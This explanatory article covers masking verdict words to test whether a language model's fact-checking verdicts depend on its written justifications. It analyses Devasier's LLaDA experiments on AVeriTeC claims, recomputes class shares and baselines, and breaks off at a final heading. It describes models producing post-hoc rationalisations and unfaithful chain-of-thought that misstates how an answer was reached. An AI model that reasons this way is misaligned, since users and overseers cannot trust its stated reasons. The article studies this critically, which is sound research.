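# Masking verdict words to test whether a model's answer depends on its justification

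## What does it mean for a verdict to depend on its justification?

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether evidence supports a claim. When a language model does the judging, it usually returns a verdict and a justification. The verdict is a label, most simply True (the evidence supports the claim) or False (the evidence refutes it). The justification is a short text that argues for the label. Nothing in the text guarantees that the justification influenced the verdict, though readers naturally take it as the reason.

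To check whether a verdict depends on its justification, an experimenter can mask the words in the justification that state the verdict and have the model predict the verdict again from the remaining text. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) ran a test of this kind on real-world claims. Interpreting the result requires a definition of "depend", which an invented example can help explain.

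Suppose the claim is that the city of Marlow Falls closed its only public library in 2022. The evidence is one entry from the city's records: the library shut on 21 March 2022 for roof repairs and reopened on 1 June. A model returns the verdict False, with this justification:

> The claim is false. City records show that the library reopened on 1 June 2022 after ten weeks of roof repairs. A shutdown for repairs is not a closure, so the evidence refutes the claim.

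The verdict words here are "false" and "refuted", both of which are on the list that Devasier blanked. Masking turns the justification into this:

> The claim is █████: city records show that the library reopened on 1 June 2022 after ten weeks of roof repairs. A shutdown for repairs is not a closure, so the evidence has █████ the claim.

A person can still work out the verdict after masking because the reason remains. If the model had written only "The claim is false, since the evidence has refuted it", masking "false" and "refuted" would have left no reason from which to infer the verdict.

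### Agreement without dependence

The unmasked justification supports False, and the verdict is False. This agreement doesn't show that the justification led to the verdict, because the model could have produced the same text in two other ways.

In one of them the model settled on False as soon as it had read the claim and the record, and then wrote sentences to support that verdict. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, call this post-hoc reasoning: steps that a model constructs to rationalise an answer it already has. They had experts annotate more than 1,000 samples of chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. About 42% of the samples that the experts judged unfaithful were post-hoc reasoning. A model can reason this way even when it writes its reasons before its answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring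 Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that the order in which a model writes two pieces of text does not make one the cause of the other.

Probing studies give direct evidence that models can hold an answer before they write any reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, at the last token before the reasoning began. They tested five models on four tasks, each with two possible answers. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. On the three tasks about anachronisms, social behaviour and sports, the probes scored above 0.9 in 14 of 15 pairings of model and task. They scored 0.69 to 0.88 on the fourth, a logic task, which was also where written reasoning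 improved accuracy most. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found that a probe could sometimes read a model's decision to call an external tool before the first token of reasoning. The reasoning may still affect the answer, but these results mean that agreement between the two is only weak evidence that it does.

In the other history, the model reads the justification but uses only its conclusion. It finds "the claim is false" and copies the label, and removing the sentence about roof repairs would not change its answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested for this with worked arithmetic problems in which every step was right and only the stated final answer was wrong. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, compared with 30% for a 14-billion-parameter model and about 1% for a 32-billion-parameter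 model. Arithmetic differs from fact-checking, and a final answer line is an unusually prominent cue, but the results for the smaller models show that a text can control an answer while its reasoning has very little effect.

### Dependence as a causal contrast

What separates these histories is how the verdict would respond to a different justification. Let C stand for the claim, E for the evidence, J for the justification and V for the verdict. Call the justification above J2, since it argues for False. Now write a rival, J1, which argues for True from the same record:

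> The claim is true. City records show that the library shut its doors on 21 March 2022. A library that shuts its doors has closed, so the evidence supports the claim.

Dependence is the difference that the swap makes to the verdict while the claim and the evidence stay fixed:

D = P(V = True | C, E, J1) − P(V = True | C, E, J2)

Each term is the probability that the model assigns to True given the items to the right of the bar. If the model assigns 0.80 to True when given J1 and 0.15 when given J2, then D = 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65. The label also flips from True to False, and the justification must have caused this because nothing else changed. If a second model assigns 0.10 to True with either justification, then D = 0. When writing its own justification, this model would answer False and then write something much like J2 below it. Its verdicts and justifications would agree perfectly, even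 though the verdict didn't depend on the justification.

The experimenter supplies J1 and J2 instead of letting the model write them because, in ordinary output, the verdict True and the arguments for it may both come from the model's first reading of the evidence. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, call this pattern a common cause, in which the written reasoning only explains a belief the model already holds. To detect it, they hold the instruction constant, replace the reasoning with a random chain, and check whether accuracy changes. With the older model GPT-4, the effect varied widely by task. Accuracy fell from 81.6% to 4.0% on multiplication, but only from 94.6% to 93.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

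Other ways of changing the text give similarly uneven results. Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short at successive sentences and asked for the answer each time. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three of their eight tasks, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) kept the question but supplied reasoning from a related one. For example, they asked whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan but supplied reasoning about Poseidon and Neptune, which points to the opposite answer. They call the resulting loss of accuracy the indirect effect, meaning the influence that reaches the answer through the reasoning. GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when given reasoning altered in this way.

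*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) describes tests on seven open-weight models that had to justify a legal verdict by naming the statute or precedent behind it. The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their outputs. The researchers then kept the facts of each case and swapped the authority for an unrelated one. The verdict changed in at most 21.7% of cases on the CaseHOLD benchmark and in 30.0% to 76.7% on two sets of court decisions. A correct citation was evidently a poor guide to whether the verdict depended on the cited authority.

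So there is no general answer to whether models depend on their reasoning, and anyone who cares about fact-checking has to measure dependence in that setting. D describes one claim, so a study has to average it over many. Most studies count changed labels or lost accuracy, which misses smaller shifts. A move from 0.40 to 0.15 is real dependence, for example, but the verdict is False both times. A large D is also not necessarily good, because J1 is a poor argument and a model that has the city's own record ought to resist it.

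D also does not measure faithfulness, the degree to which a justification reports what actually produced the verdict. A verdict can depend on a justification that gives a false account of how the verdict was produced.

### Three routes to the verdict

A value of 0.65 shows that the justification affected the verdict, but not which part of the justification was responsible. The justification can affect the verdict in three ways.

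The direct route runs from the claim and the evidence straight to the verdict, without passing through the justification. A model that reads "reopened on 1 June" in the record can answer False on the strength of that alone. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, give the formal version. With z for the instruction, x for the reasoning and y for the answer, an ordinary language model works in two stages:

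P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) × P(y | z, x)

The z in the last term represents the direct route, since the model can still see the instruction when it answers. Wang and colleagues call a process faithful only if that z drops out and the last term becomes P(y | x), so that the instruction affects the answer only through the reasoning. This definition is narrower than the usual one and seems too strict for fact-checking, because a checker that consulted the evidence only through its own summary would have no protection against a bad summary. The contrast D leaves the direct route open but holds it constant, so this route cannot create a difference between J1 and J2, although strong evidence can shrink an existing one.

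In the verdict-word route, the answer depends on words such as "false" and "refuted" in the justification. Researchers call it label leakage when a justification contains cues that reveal the verdict without giving a reason for it. In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict the answers to true-or-false questions with the help of different explanations, and scored each kind of explanation by how much it improved the prediction. A list of relevant facts scored 0.121. The same facts followed by a sentence of the form "The answer is True" scored 0.673. That sentence alone also scored 0.673, so including the facts did not raise the score when the label was already given.

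In the content route, the verdict depends on the rest of the justification, which in J2 is the reopening date and the distinction between a shutdown and a closure. People mean this route when they say that a model reached its verdict by reasoning.

Masking is meant to block the verdict-word route and leave the content route open. In the library case, J1 and J2 differ in both their verdict words and their arguments, so the 0.65 contrast reflects both differences. Masking the verdict words gives both texts the same opening, "The claim is █████", and the same ending, "the evidence has █████ the claim", so only the arguments still differ. If the model then assigns 0.50 to True after the masked J1 and 0.25 after the masked J2, the contrast falls from 0.65 to 0.25. One possible interpretation is that the content accounts for 0.25 and the verdict words for the other 0.40.

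That subtraction is only rough. The word "false" may strengthen the argument beside it, in which case the two effects do not simply add up. The text is also hard to divide. Jiang and colleagues write an explanation as the union of a part that leaks the label and a part that does not, but concede that the two are usually too entangled to separate completely. The direct route also remains available, since a model that still has the city's record in its prompt can answer False after masking without using what remains of the justification. A correct verdict on a single masked text is therefore much weaker evidence that the model depends on the justification than a contrast between two.

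### How the two kinds of model fill in a verdict

In the test, a model fills in a missing word in an otherwise complete text. How easily it can do this depends on how it generates text.

A left-to-right model, also called autoregressive, writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and conditions each token only on the ones before it. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, give the standard formula, in which the probability of a whole text is a chain of such steps:

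P(x1, …, xL) = P(x1) × P(x2 | x1) × … × P(xL | x1, …, xL−1)

Virtually all production language models generate text from left to right, according to *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026). When such a model chooses a verdict, it can take into account only the justification it has already written. That is all of the justification if the output format puts the verdict last, part of it if the verdict sits in the middle, and none of it if the verdict comes first.

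A masked diffusion model starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps. LLaDA is an 8-billion-parameter model of this kind. Nie and colleagues trained it by blanking a random share of the tokens in each training text, anywhere from none to all, and having it predict the missing ones. To generate a reply, LLaDA predicts every blank at once, keeps some of the predictions, blanks the others again, and repeats until no blanks are left. In one version, it blanks the predictions with the lowest confidence. At every step the network uses the entire text, on both sides of each blank.

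This is why only the masked diffusion model can natively fill in a verdict with text on both sides. An experimenter writes J2 into the output, leaves the verdict's position empty and reads off the probability of True. The model's training included texts with very few gaps, so a reply missing one word resembles inputs it was trained on. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *PreDiff-LM* that the left-to-right design does not natively support such infilling.

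"Natively" is the operative word, because with only two possible verdicts there is a way round. The experimenter can write out the reply twice, once with True in the gap and once with False, have the left-to-right model score both versions, and apply Bayes' rule:

P(V = True | C, E, J) = P(True | C, E) × P(J | C, E, True) ÷ [P(True | C, E) × P(J | C, E, True) + P(False | C, E) × P(J | C, E, False)]

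The result is a valid probability, but it is computed from how likely the model is to write J after each verdict. In a real model, it may differ from the probability the model gives each verdict after reading J. Experimenters using a left-to-right model therefore usually put the verdict last, so that the model reads the justification first.

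## How is the masking test run, and what did it find?

Devasier had noticed that LLaDA usually fixed its verdict within the first few steps of filling in a reply, even when the prompt asked for the justification first. Most of the justification came later, so it was unclear whether the justification influenced the verdict. Devasier examined this in two stages. In the Integrity Test, LLaDA was made to write a justification around a wrong verdict. In the Reliance Test, it was given that justification with the verdict words masked and filled in the verdict again.

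### The claims and the evidence

The claims come from *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a set of 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had already investigated. Paid annotators turned each investigation into a short series of questions and answered them from web sources. These question-answer pairs are the evidence.

One record concerns the claim that Joe Biden's lead had disappeared in Nevada, Arizona, Georgia and Pennsylvania on 11 November 2020. The annotator asked, state by state, which media organisations projected a Biden win, and found nine for Nevada, nine for Pennsylvania, two for Arizona and none for Georgia. The verdict is "refuted", and the annotator's justification is that many organisations expected Biden to win three of the four states, so his lead had not disappeared.

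The people who wrote the justifications read the claim, details such as its speaker and date, and the question-answer pairs, but never saw the original fact-checking articles. They then chose a verdict and explained it. They were instructed to spell out any calculation or common knowledge they relied on and to add no other new information. If their verdict differed from that of the person who had gathered the evidence, new annotators went over the claim again, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues discarded the claim if the disagreement persisted. Each human-written justification therefore supports, barring mistakes, the verdict that the dataset counts as correct. The justifications are short, averaging 21 tokens.

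AVeriTeC's annotators labeled each claim "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", the last of which also covers claims that are technically true but misleading. Devasier used the development set of 500 claims and reduced the task to a choice between supported and refuted. According to Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 24.4% of those claims are supported and 61.0% are refuted. Most are refuted because journalists tend to pick doubtful claims to check. The remaining 73 claims (14.6%) have one of the other two labels, and Devasier does not say whether the experiment dropped them or relabeled them as supported or refuted.

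Devasier put the question-answer pairs in the prompt, so LLaDA didn't have to search for anything. LLaDA chose the right verdict for 86.2% of claims when asked for the verdict first and 89.0% when asked for the justification first. Qwen3-8B, a left-to-right model of similar size that reasons at length before it replies, scored 89.5% and 88.0%. So for most claims, forcing a wrong verdict on LLaDA replaced a correct one it would otherwise have given.

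### The format of the reply

Devasier asked for each reply in JSON, a plain-text format with named fields, so that a program could tell the verdict from the justification. The format also gives the verdict a known position, which an experimenter needs to find the exact token to change when forcing a verdict or reopening it later.

The verdict had to be a single token for the same reason, but LLaDA's vocabulary splits "Refuted" into several, so Devasier used "True" for supported claims and "False" for refuted ones. This slightly changes the question from whether three or four question-answer pairs support a claim to whether the claim is true, and a model may have learned facts that the evidence leaves out.

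The whole reply was limited to 64 tokens, which left about 48 for the justification after the JSON punctuation and the verdict. In preliminary trials with longer outputs, LLaDA often stated the verdict inside the justification, in phrases such as "this claim is false because". Devasier wanted to follow how the verdict changed from step to step, and a justification that already contained the verdict would have confused that analysis. The limit reduced the problem, but one of the two justifications Devasier printed still opens with "The claim is true because", so the Reliance Test still needed masking.

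### From a forced verdict to a blanked justification

In both tests, the experimenter writes part of LLaDA's reply and the model fills in the rest. This requires no change to the network, because the decoding algorithm that Nie and colleagues published assigns a confidence of 1 to every position that already holds a token, so the experimenter's text stays in place. Devasier had LLaDA fill in one position at a time and keep the most probable token at each step.

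*Rethinking Reasoning with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) had earlier used the same freedom for another purpose. It describes how fixed tokens can divide a reply into a reasoning region and an answer region. An experimenter can then read the probabilities of the possible answers while the reasoning is still incomplete, or fix a known answer and have the model write reasoning that leads to it. The second method was a way to collect good reasoning for reference answers, whereas Devasier fixed a wrong answer.

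The Marlow Falls library claim, for which the correct verdict is False, shows how the procedure works.

1. Devasier's method begins by writing the wrong label, here "True", into the verdict field.
2. LLaDA fills in the justification around it. Suppose it produces this reply:

   `{"verdict": "True", "justification": "The claim is true because the library shut its doors on 21 March 2022."}`

3. The experimenter blanks every word in the justification that appears on a prepared list.
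4. The experimenter fixes the rest of the justification in place and empties the verdict field:

   `{"verdict": "█████", "justification": "The claim is █████ because the library shut its doors on 21 March 2022."}`

5. LLaDA fills in the verdict field and nothing else. The experimenter compares the new verdict with the correct one.

If LLaDA answers True in the last step, the justification may have misled it. An answer of False counts as correct, whether or not the leftover text contributed to it.

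Devasier published the list of verdict words as a single run of 21 entries in which "supported" appears twice. Sorted by meaning, the entries are these:

| Group | Entries |
|---|---|
| Labels | true, True, TRUE, false, False, FALSE |
| Support and refutation | support, supported (twice), unsupported, refute, refuted |
| Agreement and accuracy | consistent, inconsistent, accurately, inaccurately, correctly, incorrectly |
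| Phrases | no evidence, impossible to verify, impossible to determine |

The three spellings of "true" and "false" suggest that the matching was case-sensitive. Devasier doesn't say whether it also caught longer words that contain an entry, such as "supporting". Anyone can reapply a fixed list like this in exactly the same way, but it misses sentences that convey the verdict in other words, such as the annotator's remark about Biden's lead.

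### What LLaDA wrote around a wrong verdict

To sort the justifications from the Integrity Test, Devasier read about 50 of them and drew up five categories of error. A larger language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, then classified the justifications, using descriptions of those categories as its instructions.

In 44% of cases, the judge found that the justification contradicted the forced verdict and supported the correct answer. In the library example, the verdict field would contain "True", but the justification would explain that the library reopened in June. Devasier says the model maintained its "logical integrity" in such cases. The justification follows the evidence, although the reply contradicts itself.

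A further 37% of the justifications contained logical errors that led to the wrong conclusion, 13% contained invented facts that supported the wrong verdict, and 6% fell under "other". Devasier adds these figures and reports that LLaDA rationalised the wrong verdict in 56% of cases. That total may be too high, because "other" was an open-ended category and the errors in it were not necessarily rationalisations. Without that category, the figure is 50%.

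The fifth category, cherry-picking, was for justifications that used only the evidence favouring the wrong verdict. Devasier reports no share for it. The judge may never have chosen it, or those cases may be included in another figure. This somewhat affects how to interpret the 37%, since a selective argument like "the library shut its doors in March" could be classed as either cherry-picking or bad logic.

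The category behind the 44% is also loosely defined. Its description covers any justification that "does not logically support the given verdict", and adds that the text suggests a different one. A vague justification that supports neither verdict might fit the quoted words, and the judge could then have counted it as support for the correct answer. Devasier reports no comparison between the judge's classifications and a person's, so the rate of such errors is unknown.

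The Integrity Test measures how often a verdict already in place influences the justification, whereas the Reliance Test is about the justification's influence on the verdict. LLaDA also makes mistakes when its verdict isn't forced, so some of the faulty logic may have had other causes. Devasier gives no error rates for the justifications LLaDA wrote without a forced verdict. However, other causes are unlikely to explain most of the faulty logic, since LLaDA reached the wrong verdict on only 11% to 14% of claims in that condition.

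### What LLaDA answered after masking

The Reliance Test used the justifications from the Integrity Test, which Devasier calls "corrupted". LLaDA had written each one around a wrong verdict, "False" for a supported claim and "True" for a refuted claim. Devasier also ran a comparison using AVeriTeC's human-written justifications instead of LLaDA's.

| Justification in the reply | Claims | Accuracy of the new verdict |
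|---|---|---|
| LLaDA's, written around a wrong verdict | All | 57.3% |
| LLaDA's, written around a wrong verdict | Supported | 17.2% |
| LLaDA's, written around a wrong verdict | Refuted | 73.4% |
| Human-written | All | 97.1% |

The overall figure of 57.3% combines two very different results. On refuted claims, LLaDA still gave the right verdict nearly three times out of four, even though it had written the justification beside the word "True". On supported claims, it was wrong more than four times out of five. Devasier attributes the difference to fact-checking language, since words such as "hoax" point to a refutation even after masking, and to the model's tendency to answer False when the text gives little indication of the verdict.

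That tendency makes the low score on supported claims hard to interpret. LLaDA could have scored 17.2% because the justifications argued for False, or because False was its default answer to a damaged text. With human-written justifications, the model must have got nearly all the supported claims right, because they make up about a quarter of the set and the total error was under 3%. So LLaDA can answer True in this format when given a good justification. Devasier did not test what it would answer with an empty or irrelevant one.

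### Two justifications that misled the model

Devasier printed two cases in which LLaDA gave the wrong verdict in the Reliance Test, one for each label.

The supported claim was that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed to the Supreme Court on 26 October 2020. The only evidence was a question asking whether she had been confirmed and the answer "Yes". With "False" in the verdict field, LLaDA wrote that "the date of confirmation is incorrect" and that she was confirmed on 26 September 2020. LLaDA answered "False" when given this text in the Reliance Test.

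Devasier describes the September date as a hallucination, and the evidence contains no dates. But the date isn't arbitrary, since President Trump nominated Barrett on 26 September 2020 and the Senate confirmed her exactly a month later. LLaDA may have recalled a real date from its training and attached it to the wrong event, because the forced verdict required something in the claim to be wrong and the date was the only detail the evidence didn't cover. The list of masked words also contains "incorrectly" but not "incorrect", so unless the matching was looser than the list suggests, the model could still read that the date was incorrect when it chose its new verdict.

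The refuted claim was that the United Nations had removed Jammu and Kashmir from its list of unresolved disputes. The evidence in AVeriTeC is an answer stating that Jammu and Kashmir had never been on the Security Council's agenda and that the UN listed it in a separate category. With "True" in the verdict field, LLaDA wrote that the claim was true because the dispute had never been on the agenda, "indicating it has been removed".

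Here the model had the relevant fact but drew the wrong conclusion from it, since nobody can remove an item from a list that never contained it. Masking removes the word "true" but leaves the whole faulty inference, including the statement that the UN had removed the dispute. LLaDA then answered True. This case is closer than the Barrett case to what the test is meant to detect, because no single remaining word amounts to a label. But the remaining text still repeats the claim as a fact, and a model could match that statement to the claim without following the inference.

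Two chosen failures can illustrate the mechanism without showing how common it is. Devasier also doesn't show LLaDA's verdicts on these claims before the intervention. If LLaDA was already wrong about Jammu and Kashmir, the justification didn't change its verdict.

### Devasier's conclusion and its limits

Devasier concludes from the gap between 57.3% and 97.1% that LLaDA's verdicts are "strongly causally dependent" on the quality of the justification. This conclusion also explains why, in the same paper, accuracy fell when LLaDA had to write most of the justification before it could settle the verdict. If the model conditions on its own errors, writing more can make the verdict worse.

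The causal wording is supported, because Devasier supplied the justifications instead of only observing them, and a gap of almost 40 percentage points is far too large to arise if LLaDA ignored the justification field. The word "quality" goes further than the evidence, because the human-written justifications differed from LLaDA's in several ways at once. They were better reasoned, but they also argued for the correct verdict every time, came from a different writer and were probably shorter. The gap therefore shows that the text matters, but not that the soundness of its reasoning does.

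Devasier acknowledges several limits. The experiments cover one model, LLaDA-8B, and other kinds of diffusion model may behave differently. The prompt included evidence gathered by human annotators, which makes the task easier than fact-checking from scratch. It is also unknown whether the pattern would hold in advanced mathematics, where a solution requires intermediate steps. All results come from single runs. LLaDA always takes the most probable token, so a repeat run would produce identical output and would not show how much the figures would vary with a different sample of claims.

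Later work has reduced the worry about relying on one model. Liao and Li (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the State*, tested LLaDA and two other diffusion models, iLLaDA and Dream. They reopened the answer slot and supplied new evidence but kept the rationale, and found that it could lead the model back to its old answer. In Dream, the effect was negligible on short free-form questions.

Some details of the procedure are unclear, and they affect what the numbers mean. Devasier writes that the Reliance Test used the corrupted justifications from the Integrity Test, which could mean all of them or only the 56% that argued for the wrong verdict. If it used all of them, then 44% of the "corrupted" texts supported the correct answer, and a model that faithfully followed every argument would often have been right. Devasier also doesn't say explicitly whether the claim and the evidence stayed in the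 prompt while LLaDA filled in the new verdict. They probably did, in which case LLaDA could have reached the verdict from them without relying on the justification.

The most consequential omission is that Devasier describes masking in connection with LLaDA's texts but doesn't say whether the human-written justifications behind the 97.1% were masked too. According to the dataset's data card, *AVeriTeC* (2024), each record keeps the label and the justification in separate fields, but an annotator can still repeat the label in the justification. One did so in a record about a Florida couple supposedly arrested for selling golden tickets to heaven, explaining that the story was an April Fool's joke and ending with "so the claim is refuted". Other annotators left the label out, including one who wrote only that a building in North Korea "was indeed destroyed". If Devasier masked only LLaDA's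 justifications, LLaDA could copy the verdict from human texts like the one about the golden tickets, and part of the 97.1% would come from that copying.

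## What do the reported accuracies show once baselines are counted?

Most AVeriTeC claims are refuted, so a model that knew nothing could beat 50% accuracy by answering False every time. The reported accuracy of 57.3% should therefore be compared with that strategy's score rather than with 50%. Devasier doesn't report that score, but the published figures are enough to calculate it.

### How many of the claims were supported?

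Overall accuracy is an average of the accuracies on the two kinds of claim, weighted by how many there are of each. Let s be the share of supported claims. In the Reliance Test, LLaDA got 17.2% of supported claims and 73.4% of refuted claims right, so:

57.3 = 17.2 × s + 73.4 × (1 − s)

Solving for s gives 16.1 ÷ 56.2, or about 0.286. By this arithmetic, 28.6% of the claims were supported and 71.4% were refuted.

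These shares can be checked against the dataset. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026), a study of how language models judge claims with mixed evidence, lists 122 supported, 305 refuted, 38 conflicting and 35 not-enough-evidence claims in the development set. If Devasier dropped the last two groups, 427 claims remain, of which 122 (28.6%) are supported.

Relabeling the 73 extra claims would not have produced an overall accuracy close to 57.3%. With the same two class accuracies, the overall figure would be 59.7% if all 73 counted as refuted and 51.5% if all counted as supported. If one group counted as refuted and the other as supported, it would be 55.4% or 55.8%, depending on which group got which label.

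The reported accuracies also suggest that Devasier dropped them. The paper gives the size of the set as 500, but accuracies of 57.3% and 97.1% would then require 286.5 and 485.5 correct answers, which is impossible. The true size was almost certainly 427 or very near it. Counts of 21 out of 122 and 224 out of 305 reproduce the two class accuracies, but together they make 245 out of 427, or 57.4% rather than 57.3%. One unusable reply or a truncated decimal would explain the difference.

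Leaving these claims out was sensible, because neither True nor False is the right answer to them. It also raised the accuracy of always answering False ("refuted") from 61.0% on the full set to 71.4% on the reduced one.

Devasier probably ran the Reliance Test on all of LLaDA's justifications, not only the 56% that defended the wrong verdict, because the implied class shares match those of the whole set. The subset would have the same shares only if LLaDA defended wrong verdicts about equally often for both kinds of claim, and there is some reason to doubt that. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) asked the left-to-right model Llama 3.1 to write documents supporting claims, and it sometimes refused when it judged the claim false. If LLaDA also tends not to support such claims, refuted claims would be underrepresented in the subset.

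### What a habit of answering False would score

With the class sizes known, arithmetic recovers the number of times LLaDA gave each answer:

| Claims | LLaDA answered True | LLaDA answered False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 21 | 101 | 122 |
| Refuted | 81 | 224 | 305 |
| All | 102 | 325 | 427 |

LLaDA answered False for 83% of supported claims, 73% of refuted claims and 76% of claims overall. Always answering False would give an accuracy of 71.4%, the majority baseline. LLaDA's accuracy was 14 percentage points lower.

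That comparison is a little harsh, since LLaDA did sometimes answer True. A fairer baseline would answer False on a randomly chosen 76% of the claims. It would be right on 76% of the refuted claims and 24% of the supported ones, so its expected accuracy is 0.714 × 0.761 + 0.286 × 0.239, or about 61%. LLaDA did slightly worse than this too.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so class size doesn't affect it. Any strategy that ignores the claim scores 50% on average, however often it answers False. LLaDA's balanced accuracy is (17.2 + 73.4) ÷ 2, or 45.3%.

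| How the verdicts arise | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy (all by arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Always False | 71.4% (arithmetic) | 50% |
| False for a random 76% of claims | 61% (arithmetic) | 50% |
| LLaDA, given its own masked justifications | 57.3% | 45.3% |
| LLaDA, ordinary reply with the verdict first | 86.2% | At least 76% |
| LLaDA, given human-written justifications | 97.1% | At least about 95% |

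The last two rows give minimums because Devasier doesn't report separate accuracies for supported and refuted claims in those conditions. Each minimum assumes that every error fell on a supported claim.

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends balanced accuracy for language models that act as judges, but advises reading it alongside the full table of right and wrong answers, because very different patterns of error can produce the same average. Some fact-checking studies now report both accuracy and balanced accuracy. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) report 65.0% accuracy and 57.6% balanced accuracy for one system on AVeriTeC claims.

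A score below 50% can still carry information. If the claims are treated as independent, the 95% interval around 45.3% runs from about 41% to 49.5% (arithmetic), so the shortfall is probably real, though only just. The score is below 50% because LLaDA answered False more often for supported claims than for refuted ones, by about 9 percentage points. LLaDA had written the texts for supported claims around the verdict False, so a difference in this direction is what one would expect if the texts influenced the verdicts. That influence looks weak compared with LLaDA's general tendency to answer False. But if the evidence stayed in the prompt, it favored the opposite verdicts, so the 9 points understate the influence of the texts.

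Devasier attributes the habit to an association, probably learned in pretraining, between a claim being fact-checked and its being false. The habit may extend beyond fact-checking. *RBCorr* (2026) reports a moderate bias towards "No" on yes-or-no questions in every model it covers, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar tendency to answer "no" whatever the logic of the question. Whether the tendency helps depends on the mistakes a model was already making. Prompts that encouraged "no" lowered accuracy on one set of contract questions, where wrong "yes" answers were rare, and raised it on another, where they were common. On AVeriTeC, a bias towards False raises accuracy considerably, because five claims in seven are refuted.

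The majority baseline also changes how some of Devasier's other results look. Llama 3.1, an ordinary left-to-right model, scored 69.7% when it gave the verdict first and 72.5% when it gave the justification first, both about what it would have scored by always answering False. LLaDA's accuracy fell to 71.9% when Devasier held back the verdict until 90% of the justification was in place. Without the accuracy for each class, nobody can tell whether LLaDA was still evaluating the claims at that point or had mostly defaulted to False.

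Models' preference for particular answers distorted an earlier measure of whether their answers depend on their reasoning. Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes by how often each gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought, and treated an unchanged answer as a sign that the reasoning was unfaithful. But a model that always picks "A" also gives the same answer both times, so its preference for a letter makes it look unfaithful. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on other models and then divided each score by the rate at which the model chose the same letter after they shuffled the answer options. After this correction, the weaker models' high unfaithfulness scores became low.

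The corrected measure tracked plain accuracy closely, with an R² of 0.74 compared with 0.025 before the correction, and Bentham and colleagues doubted that it measured faithfulness. Balanced accuracy likewise removes the advantage LLaDA gets from answering False, but it doesn't show what produced the remaining right and wrong answers.

### Many of the "corrupted" texts argued for the right verdict

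The baselines so far don't account for what the justifications argued. If the Reliance Test used all of LLaDA's justifications, including the 44% that supported the correct answer, a model that always gave the answer its justification argued for would score about 44%, while a model that answered from the claim and evidence alone would score near LLaDA's ordinary 86.2%.

The observed 57.3% lies between the two. Estimating from it how often LLaDA followed the argument requires an assumption about what LLaDA answered otherwise, which Devasier didn't measure. If LLaDA followed the argument for a share f of claims and gave its ordinary verdict on the rest, then 44 × f + 86.2 × (1 − f) = 57.3, which makes f about 68%. If it answered False on the rest, as Devasier suggests, 71.4 replaces 86.2 and f is about 51%.

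The class accuracies fit the False default better. If LLaDA followed arguments equally often for both kinds of claim, the first version would require it to get only about 52% to 55% of supported claims right in its ordinary replies (arithmetic). That is possible, but nearly all of its errors in those replies would then be on supported claims.

Following the arguments also can't account for all of LLaDA's correct answers. It got 224 refuted claims right, but only about 188 of the 427 texts (44%) argued for the correct verdict, counting both kinds of claim. Even if every text in the judge's "other" category also favoured the correct verdict, the total would be about 214. Unless the judge misread enough texts to explain the gap, some of the correct answers came from something else, such as the evidence or a habit of answering False.

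It also matters how the 44% divides between supported and refuted claims. If LLaDA often failed to defend false claims, as Llama 3.1 sometimes did for Bakke and Heggelund, then many texts written around "True" would have argued for False, while few written around "False" would have argued for True. A model that followed the arguments would then do well on refuted claims and badly on supported ones, which is the pattern Devasier found. The asymmetry is therefore weaker evidence of a False default than it appears. Publishing the judge's categories separately for supported and refuted claims would show how much of the asymmetry the arguments themselves explain.

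### The agreement rates repeat the accuracies

To confirm the explanation of the asymmetry, Devasier reports that LLaDA followed "refuted justifications" 85.6% of the time and "supported justifications" only 26.6%. At least one of these figures is not a separate measurement of how LLaDA responded to arguments on that side, though both appear to be.

LLaDA answered False for 73.4% of refuted claims, so it answered True for the other 26.6%. The texts for those 26.6% are the ones it had written around "True". This figure is evidently the error rate on refuted claims, so it adds no new information and can't confirm an explanation of the accuracies.

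By the same reasoning, the rate for "refuted justifications" should be the error rate on supported claims, which is 100 − 17.2, or 82.8%. Devasier reports 85.6% and doesn't explain the difference. Out of 122 claims, 104 would be 85.2% and 105 would be 86.1%, so 85.6% must either be a mistake or come from a different number of claims.

If this reading is right, "follow" is also misleading, because it means only that the new verdict matched the label Devasier had forced, whatever argument the text contained. For example, the Marlow Falls library claim is false, but LLaDA might write a justification around "True" that still explains that the library reopened in June. If it then answers False, it has followed the argument, but under the agreement rate this counts as a failure to follow a "supported justification".

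A large gap between the two rates also does not show that refuting texts are more persuasive. A model that always answered False would score 100% on refuted justifications and 0% on supported ones without reading any of them. A model that answered False for a random 76% of claims would score about 76% and 24%, which is not far from Devasier's figures.

### Why 57.3% against 97.1% is not a clean comparison

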